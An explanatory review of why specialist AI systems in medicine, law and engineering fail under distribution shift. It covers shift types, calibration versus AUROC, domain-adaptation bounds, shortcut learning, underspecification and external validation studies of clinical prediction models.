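# Why specialist AI systems make errors outside the setting they were trained for, and how those errors can be detected

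## What a specialist system is and when it leaves its competence

A specialist AI system is one that developers have trained, fine-tuned, prompted or supplied with documents for a single professional domain, such as medicine, law or engineering. Examples include software that marks suspicious tissue on endoscopy images, chatbots for employment law, and surrogate models, which are learned models that engineers use in place of slow simulations. Such systems can be accurate in the hospital, jurisdiction or operating range that their training data came from, but wrong when that setting changes. For example, a widely used alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) had to be deactivated because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*.

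Statisticians, machine-learning researchers, clinicians and engineers study these failures, often under different names. They disagree about whether specialised models are more or less reliable than general ones, and about whether software can detect an unfamiliar input in time to withhold an answer.

### Three ways of making a specialist

The oldest way to build a specialist system is to train a predictor only on domain data. A skin-lesion classifier, for instance, takes an image and outputs one diagnosis from a fixed list. It leaves its competence when the images differ from those it learned from, or when the right diagnosis is missing from the list. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reviews a 2019 international skin-imaging competition in which both happened. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each diagnosis, fell from 82.0% on familiar benchmark images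 to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety seen in a clinic. Diagnoses absent from training were especially hard. A classifier with no way to abstain will label an unfamiliar disease as one of the diseases on its list.

A predictor can also leave its competence when the patients are ordinary but their records lack the inputs it needs. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a kidney-disease model applied to MIMIC, a database of hospital records. Seven of the model's inputs had to be estimated because the records lacked them, and its ranking of patients by risk was close to random. The patients themselves may have been ordinary.

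Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on a smaller, domain-specific dataset. Meditron3-8B, for example, is a biomedical version of the general model Llama 3.1. The limits of such a model's competence are hard to find because it produces fluent text on any subject. Its answers can read the same whether a question is covered by the fine-tuning data, only by the earlier general text, or by neither. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) warn in *One Patient, Many Contexts* that fine-tuning also risks fitting a model too closely to a narrow definition of its task and can worsen its performance on other tasks.

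A developer can instead leave the general model unchanged and give it a domain prompt or a document library. Systems with a library usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters and high-quality documents came close to the accuracy of fine-tuned models with 27 billion parameters, at about a tenth of the computing cost, though only on multiple-choice questions. A system with a library is outside its competence when the library holds nothing suitable for the case. Li and colleagues note that suitable material is scarcest for patients from poor regions, marginalised groups and speakers of less common languages. A system with only a prompt depends on what the general model learned and how well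 the prompt describes the task.

A model can also answer wrongly when it has the right document. *HealthContradict* found that when Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's first answer was wrong, it kept that answer in 66.5% of cases despite being given a correct document. When its first answer was right, a misleading document led it to a wrong one in 58.7% of cases. The rates for Meditron3-8B were lower, at 38.3% and 31.9%.

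Developers can combine all these methods in one product. Whichever they choose, a narrow scope has the advantage of leaving fewer tasks to test, but it does not necessarily make the system better at those tasks. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* makes the point that restricting the tasks and tools of AI agents for examining tissue samples can simplify validation but does not guarantee higher accuracy.

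### How the cases in use can differ from the training data

Let x be an input, such as a scan or a contract clause, and y the right answer to it. The training distribution P(x, y) gives how often each pair of input and answer occurs in the data the model learned from. The deployment distribution Q(x, y) gives how often each pair occurs in the cases the model is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

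In medicine, training data reflect workflows, coding conventions and billing incentives as well as biology. *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship* points out that a model trained on records from an academic centre with aggressive sepsis protocols therefore learns different signals from one trained at a community hospital, even though both sets of records may be accurate.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. Usage had become muddled: some researchers defined covariate shift as a change that leaves P(y|x) alone, others as a change in P(y|x) itself. (P(y|x) means the probability of answer y given input x.) Their scheme rests on the fact that a joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

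P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same, so each input still has the same right answer as before. In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and others call it label shift. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer.

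| | Medicine | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A heart-risk model built on patients aged 40 to 60 receives patients over 75; a given set of measurements still carries the same risk | A tool that finds liability clauses, trained on leases, receives software licences | A surrogate model of airflow, fitted at low speeds, receives high speeds; the physics is the same |
| Prevalence shift | A cancer detector moves from a referral hospital to a screening clinic, where cancer is rarer | A tool for finding documents relevant to a lawsuit moves from a file where one in five is relevant to an archive where one in 200 is | A defect detector trained on equal numbers of good and faulty parts goes to a production line where faults are rare |
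| Concept shift | A new guideline lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, and a reading once below it is now above | Parliament repeals a statute, and the same question has a new answer | A revised standard shortens the permitted crack, and a part that once passed now fails |

The type of shift to expect depends partly on whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues link covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the answer, such as card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They link prevalence shift to problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. For these problems, they define concept shift as a change in P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for a given answer, for instance when a disease begins to present differently.

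Real moves from one site to another seldom fit just one of these categories. When both factors change at once, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve, at least in 2012. Even the simple cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a chest X-ray system starts to receive more images with cloudy patches. Pneumonia may have become more common (prevalence shift), in which case the system should assign any given image a higher probability of pneumonia. Or the hospital may have begun to scan different patients (covariate shift), in which case the probability for a given image could stay the same. Someone who knows the hospital has to decide which happened because, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts under the paper's assumptions.

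Distribution shift makes errors more likely but does not guarantee them. A surrogate model may stay accurate slightly beyond its training range if the physics there is smooth, and any model can be wrong about a case from the middle of its training distribution. Being outside the training distribution therefore overlaps with being outside the model's competence but is not the same thing, and a method that detects one may miss the other.

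### Why a model can rank well and still give wrong probabilities

Two measures are common in tests of predictive models. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients, about 10 of them have or develop the disease.

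The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged even though every probability is then wrong. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million people. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had a slightly better 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would lead to a good deal of unnecessary treatment. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

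Prevalence shift produces this kind of fault by a simple route. It leaves P(x|y) alone, so positive cases and negative cases each keep the scores they had, and the AUROC, which compares one of each, stays put. The correct probability for a given input does change. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × (deployment odds of disease ÷ training odds of disease)

A model calibrated at a site where 20% of patients have a disease might assign one patient a 50% risk. At a site where 2% have it, the correct risk for the same patient is about 7.5%, but the model still outputs 50%.

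Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changes in class frequency on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then removed test images from some classes so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the shift, and decision thresholds tuned on the development data no longer suited the new class frequencies. The AUROC was unaffected because it does not depend on class frequencies, which were all that changed. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence corrected most of these problems. Of 53 research works that used the same data, the team found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibrating.

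Outside such experiments, errors are harder to trace to a single cause. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested a model on volunteers who had enrolled years after those in its training data, and prevalence differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The AUROC held up, but the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 2.06. The predicted risks were therefore too low for high-risk patients and too high for low-risk patients. A pure prevalence shift should move all the log-odds by the same amount and leave the slope unchanged, so prevalence alone probably does not explain the result. Van Calster and colleagues report an even clearer mismatch in a model of coronary artery disease, which was developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and applied in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The difference in prevalence alone should have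 made the model underestimate risk in Innsbruck, but it overestimated it.

*Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that the AUROC can also change with the mix of patients, even if the model remains valid. Ranking patients correctly is harder in a clinic that sees mostly early, subtle disease than in one that sees mostly advanced cases.

### One test at two prevalences

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of its positive results that are correct. For a clinician with a flagged patient it is often the number that matters, and it depends on prevalence:

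PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose both are 90%. Among 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence, 200 are ill, and the test flags 180 of them along with 80 of the 800 healthy patients. So 180 of the 260 positive results are correct, which is a positive predictive value of 69%. At 2% prevalence, 20 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the test flags 18 of them along with 98 healthy patients. So 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, or about 16%.

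The model is the same at both clinics, and so is its overall accuracy, at 900 correct results out of 1,000. At the second clinic, though, simply declaring everyone healthy would give 980 correct results.

A 2025 competition on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can progress to cancer, showed the same arithmetic with real images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 11 teams. The best entry had an AUROC of 0.920 on a test set in which about 12% of images showed early neoplasia, the abnormal growth that doctors look for. When its threshold was set to find 90% of the neoplasia, 32% of the images it flagged were true positives. The organisers then resampled the test set to one image with neoplasia per 100 normal ones, which is closer to the proportion in a surveillance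 clinic. The share of flagged images that were true positives fell to 3.5%, or roughly 28 false alarms for every correct one, and no other team did better.

### Contextual errors

The measures above suit systems that output a score or a label. Language models give advice, which can be wrong in ways that a table of sensitivities does not capture. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (Li and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) calls these failures contextual errors and defines them as outputs that look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation.

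Three medical examples concern specialty, geography and socioeconomic circumstances. In the first, a patient with a rare disease has neurological and pulmonary symptoms. A neurologist and a pulmonologist each consider a limited range of diagnoses, and nobody looks for a single disorder that could explain both sets of symptoms. In the second, a risk score used in an international study does not account for regional differences in disease prevalence and the delivery of care, and patients with similar health profiles receive different scores. In the third, a patient with severe symptoms has not followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. The obvious response, a reminder to book the appointment, does not help someone who lives far from the clinic, has no transport or childcare, or cannot take time off work.

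These are hypothetical vignettes in an opinion article, so they illustrate what the term covers but give no evidence of how often such errors occur. In the first and third, clinicians make the mistake, and the worry is that models trained on similarly divided data will reproduce it. Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model adapts its reasoning to the setting without retraining.

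Contextual errors differ from two more familiar faults, fabrication and ignorance within the domain. Suppose a tenant asks a legal chatbot how much notice a landlord must give. If the chatbot cites a statute that does not exist, it has fabricated a fact, and the answer is wrong everywhere. If it never learned the rule and guesses badly, the fault is ignorance within the domain, and a tenant in the place the chatbot was built for would get the same bad answer. If it correctly gives a neighbouring state's rule, the error is contextual, because the answer would be right for a tenant there. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe context switching as applying existing knowledge flexibly, without needing new knowledge. The distinction can be unclear, since a model that never learned the local rule may give the neighbouring state's rule instead.

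Contextual errors and distribution shift overlap too. Write z for a fact that bears on the answer but is missing from the input, such as the tenant's state. If the rules themselves stay fixed, the right answer to the bare question depends on the mix of states among the people who ask it:

Q(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) Q(z|x), summed over all values of z

When the chatbot is moved from one state to another, Q(y|x) changes even if neither state has changed its laws. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift, and it happens here because the input doesn't include the state. But a contextual error can also occur without any shift. If most patients at the hospital that supplied the training data have a car, the advice will be wrong for the patient without transport, even if that patient lives only a few streets away.

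## Why accuracy in one setting does not guarantee accuracy in another

Developers usually test a model on cases chosen at random from the same collection as the training data. The test cases therefore follow the training distribution P, and a good score is evidence that the model will do well on further cases from P. The score is not evidence of how the model will do on cases from a different distribution Q unless developers know how P and Q are related. Learning theory specifies what they would need to know about that relationship.

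### An upper limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error of a yes-or-no classifier in a new setting. They call the setting that supplied the training data the source and the new setting the target. Let H be the set of models that a training method could produce, for example all linear classifiers on a given list of measurements. Then for every model h in H,

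target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong, which an ordinary test estimates.

The second term contains the HΔH-divergence, d(P, Q), which measures how different the inputs of the two settings are for models in H. Take any two models h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

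d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ of | Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

This formula does not use the right answers, so unlabelled inputs from both settings are enough to estimate the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can reach. It is small if one model in H works well in both settings.

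To prove the bound, let h\* be the model that reaches λ. On target cases, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong. The rate at which the two models disagree is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher on target inputs than on source inputs. On source inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the source and target errors of h\*, which add up to λ.

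Suppose a tool that classifies contract clauses has a source error of 5%, and half the divergence is 10%. If λ is 2%, the tool will be wrong about at most 17% of clauses in the new setting, but if λ is 40%, that limit rises to 55%, which is too high to be useful. A developer cannot tell from unlabelled contracts which value is closer to the truth, because λ includes an error on target cases, and measuring an error requires correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

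Under concept shift, λ can be large even when the divergence is zero. If parliament repeals a statute and clients keep asking the same questions, the inputs have not changed, so the divergence is zero. But if the repeal reverses the answer to 30% of the questions, any single model must be wrong about each of those questions either before or after the repeal, so λ is at least 0.30. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier can fail on the target despite a low divergence, because the bound mainly compares inputs.

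Researchers often assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so in their experiments on product reviews, reasonably arguing that words of praise are much the same for books and for kitchenware. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, leaves λ out on the expectation that larger models will make it negligible. Larger models may well help when both settings share a rule that is too complicated for small models, but they cannot help when the right answer to the same input differs between settings. A later bound, in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), measures the discrepancy between source and target in another way but still grows with it.

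### When the model does not receive the context

The same input has more than one right answer when the answer depends on context the input leaves out, such as a patient's region or a tenant's state. As with the tenants' chatbot, how often an answer appears among training cases with that input is then an average of how often it appears in each context, weighted by each context's share of those cases.

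Training drives a model towards this average. Suppose a share r of the training cases with input x are positive and the model outputs probability p for them. Its average logarithmic loss on these cases, the usual training objective, is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = r. The objective does not reward accuracy in each context separately.

Suppose that patients with a certain record have a risk of 0.8 in region A and 0.1 in region B, and that 90% of the training patients with that record come from A. The model learns

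0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

This estimate is slightly too low for patients in A and more than seven times too high for patients in B. A random test set from the same data would not reveal either error, because the model is calibrated for the two regions combined, where about 73 in every 100 such patients have the disease.

| Training data | Prediction in A (true risk 0.8) | Prediction in B (true risk 0.1) |
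|---|---|---|
| 90% from A, region not recorded | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 99% from A, region not recorded | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50% from A, region not recorded | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 90% from A, region recorded | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Adding cases from A makes the prediction for B worse. Adding cases from both regions in the original proportions only makes the estimate of 0.73 more precise, and using equal numbers from each region produces a figure that is wrong in both. Recording each patient's region solves the problem without any additional patients. If the region is recorded for 1,000 training patients, the 100 from B are enough to estimate the risk there to within about six percentage points.

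The bound leads to the same conclusion. If a model sees only this record and must answer yes or no, the best single answer without the region is "no". That is wrong for 73% of the training mix and 10% of patients in B, so λ is 0.83. With the region, a model can answer "yes" in A and "no" in B, and λ falls to 0.29. However, half the divergence rises from zero to 0.9, because models can now treat patients from B differently and B supplied only a tenth of the training data. Once the region is recorded, the two groups no longer need conflicting answers to the same input. The problem becomes a shortage of cases from B, which a developer can at least detect and address.

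If B had supplied no cases, recording the region would not have helped. Zhao (2026) proves the general case in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in the right answers for a group of inputs that occur in the target but never in the source. The answers in one world are the opposite of those in the other. The source data are identical in both worlds, so a training method that uses only those data must produce the same model in both, and that model is wrong about the group in at least one of them. The argument assumes that nothing else constrains the missing answers. An engineer who knows that an airflow changes smoothly with speed has such a constraint, but a lawyer has none when asking about a state whose statutes were never in the system.

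Users of a language model can often supply the context in their question. Zhao compares examples in a prompt to a tiny dataset from the target setting, and warns that unrepresentative examples can lead the model to infer the wrong rule.

### Cues that work only in the training setting

A model can also make errors when it relies on a cue that predicts the answer in one setting but not in another. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as practical use. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the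 positions no longer matched the categories, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape.

At least three rules would sort those training pictures correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. To show which rule the system learned, a test set must include pictures in which position does not predict the category, because all three rules give the same answers on pictures with the same arrangement.

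Image classifiers have similarly relied on grass to recognise cows, and chest X-ray models have learned to recognise the hospital an image came from. Geirhos and colleagues describe a language model that seemed to judge arguments but relied on cue words such as "not". Its performance dropped to chance on a version of the test without such cues.

In some cases the shortcut is the best available rule for the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. But the classifier was meant to help with the diagnosis, before doctors had marked the lesions.

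Zhao describes a simple model of the problem in which one feature always gives the right answer and a second gives it with a probability that depends on the setting. If that probability is 95% in training and 30% in use, a classifier that relies on the second feature falls from 95% accuracy to 30%. The classifier may still rely on the second feature if it is easier to learn than the first. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

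Geirhos and colleagues find that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because more data from the same setting would contain the same link. Adding pictures of cows on beaches would help a model separate the cow from the grass, whereas adding more pictures of cows on grass would not. In Zhao's terms, the training data have to include settings in which the reliability of the second feature varies, because otherwise a model cannot learn from the data that the feature is unstable.

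### Models with equal test scores that diverge later

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way often have different defects, which would not be expected if the training data forced them all towards the same shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently outside that distribution, and which one the procedure returns may depend only on the random numbers used to start training.

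A simple example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Fitting the early curve more carefully cannot show which case is right, but outside knowledge of how long patients stay infectious could.

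D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores to predict pressure inside the eye, using records from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can replace another, and each score used a different selection. All the scores did about equally well on British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, so picking the score that did best on British participants would have been little better than picking one at random for use on non-British participants.

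Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of fine-tuning. AUROC varied more between the models on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration on each of four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. With 287 images from the new camera type, some extra variation would arise by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it (p = 0.007). The evidence from a similar experiment on skin conditions was weaker because chance could explain the differences between models for most skin types.

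The last medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen versions of it had similar scores on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the versions' scores differed more from one another. Changing the records in this way should have made little difference to models that relied on physiology alone. All fifteen had come to depend, to different degrees, on when and how staff order tests, which varies between hospitals.

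A successful test at a new site is evidence about the particular trained model that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues draw this conclusion from experiments with language models, where changing only the random seed altered the results on specially designed tests. If a vendor retrains the model with the same code and data, the new version may behave differently at that site.

### What the theory leaves open

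A given move may still do no harm. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is an upper limit that has to hold in the worst case, and the actual error can be far below it. In the example of the two regions, the model that receives the region is wrong about only 10% of patients in B, yet the three terms of its bound add up to more than 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. In the experiments on product reviews, the estimated distance from book reviews to clothing reviews was by itself well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The distances were still useful for comparing sources, since more distant sources did lead to higher error.

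*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on tasks such as classifying satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy within the training distribution was strongly correlated with accuracy outside it, and the relation was more precise than existing theory would predict. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue images, which is a reason for caution in medicine. Even when the correlation is strong, all the models could lose 20 percentage points of accuracy outside the training distribution and still rank in the same order.

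This result need not conflict with the finding on genetic scores, because the two studies compared different things. Miller and colleagues varied the architecture, the amount of data and the length of training, so some of their models were much better than others. D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models that were almost equally good. A model with a large advantage on the standard test will probably also do better at a new site, but an advantage of half a percentage point may not carry over.

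The correlation between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy elsewhere can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits, where colour was a misleading cue and some labels were wrong. When the models fitted the wrong labels exactly, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse outside it. The reversal disappeared when the labels were correct, and also when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong ones. Medical and legal labels contain mistakes too, but how often they cause this reversal in practice is an open question.

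### When a result can be carried over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked which assumptions would justify applying a result in a new population. They studied causal effects when researchers have run an experiment in one population and can only observe the second. An effect is transportable if the available data and the stated assumptions uniquely determine its value in the second population.

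The assumptions take the form of a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable carries a marker, researchers can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment.

In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, the effect at each age carries over, and the researchers need only apply New York's age distribution:

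P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all ages z

Here do(x) means that the experimenters assign treatment x, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 90% of patients under 60 and 60% of older ones. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles are under 60, the cure rate there is 81%. If only 40% of patients in New York are under 60, the cure rate there is 72%.

The formula is valid if, once the treatment and z are known, knowing the city gives no further information about the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a z S-admissible. Whether z meets this condition depends on why the populations differ. Suppose the researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency differs between the cities. Proficiency doesn't affect the outcome, but it is related to age, which does affect it. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers acquire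 the language earlier and the ages are the same, but not if the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know from some other source why proficiency differs.

Pearl and Bareinboim note that their method can also carry statistical findings from one observational study to another, and the same reasoning applies to predictive models. If regions A and B differ only because nobody in A is vaccinated and everybody in B is, a model that receives vaccination status can give the right risk, 0.8 or 0.1, to each patient in a third region that supplied no training data. Because a model that receives only the region's name cannot do this, it is better to record the variable that explains the difference, if it is known.

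Using a predictive model in a new setting is justified when three conditions hold. The training data must cover the inputs that occur there, the recorded information must have the same relation to the answer in both settings, and the model must use that relation rather than a shortcut that worked equally well in the original setting. A known difference between the settings is acceptable if it can be corrected for, as a pure prevalence shift can. Experts can sometimes defend the first two conditions from knowledge of the physics, the disease or the law. No test on the original distribution can establish the third, which requires tests in which the suspect cues change, or labelled cases from the new setting.

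## Clinical prediction models tested in other hospitals

External validation means testing a trained model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. The testers run the unchanged model on the new hospital's patients and compare its outputs with the recorded diagnoses or outcomes. They compare the results with those of an internal test on held-out cases from the original institutions. Some tests use old records. In others, the model scores patients as they arrive, sometimes silently, meaning that the hospital stores the scores but does not show them to clinicians.

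An external validation result applies to one model, in one place, over one period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model can be validated once and for all. Many models are never tested on outside data at all. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies included external validation. Where studies reported both internal and external results, the AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data.

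### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

An early test of this kind in radiology used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one neural network on images from NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

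| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The third network scored 0.931 on its internal test, which combined images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The networks performed significantly worse at the outside hospital in three of the five possible comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital networks tested on Indiana images. Only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so these comparisons could easily have missed a real drop.

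The drop in a model's score at a new hospital can overstate or understate what that hospital loses by using it instead of a model trained there. The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at NIH, but a network trained at NIH scored only 0.033 higher there, so much of the drop arose because the NIH images were harder to rank. The NIH network's score fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 lower than that of the network trained there.

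The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The difference in pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, explains the higher combined score. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only the hospital each came from, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

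A network can use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals as a shortcut only if it can distinguish the hospitals' images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a similar shortcut was available within one hospital.

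To check whether networks used the hospital's pneumonia rate, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the difference between the two hospitals' rates varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had few cases.

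In the original comparison, the network trained on pooled data from both hospitals scored best of the three in Indiana, so pooling did no visible harm. However, it made the internal test far overstate how well the network would perform at other hospitals. More recent results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reports that specificity fell by up to 24% in external tests, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%, and that training on data from several centres helped.

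### Epic's prediction tools

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies electronic health records, trains prediction tools on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to all its customers. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 studies of these tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. Five tools had enough studies to pool:

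| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

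No pooled result exceeded 0.79. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, Epic's confidence interval lay entirely above the pooled one. Two other tools, each tested in a single study, scored higher than any pooled result. A model that predicts death in intensive care scored 0.89, against Epic's figure of 0.90, and a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed scored 0.84.

The averages are a poor guide to how well a tool will work at a particular hospital. For each of the five tools, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The averages may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

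Some of the shortfall comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only people with cancer, a narrower group that is harder to rank. The third study tested it on 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82, higher than in the other two but still well below Epic's 0.89. The lowest readmission AUROC, 0.51, came from patients receiving antibiotics through a drip at home.

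The same alert threshold can produce a different share of correct alerts even when the AUROC is similar. Two studies of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan found AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62, but at a threshold of 6, 12% of alerts were correct in one study and 8% in the other. Patel and colleagues could not compare calibration because most of the studies had not reported it.

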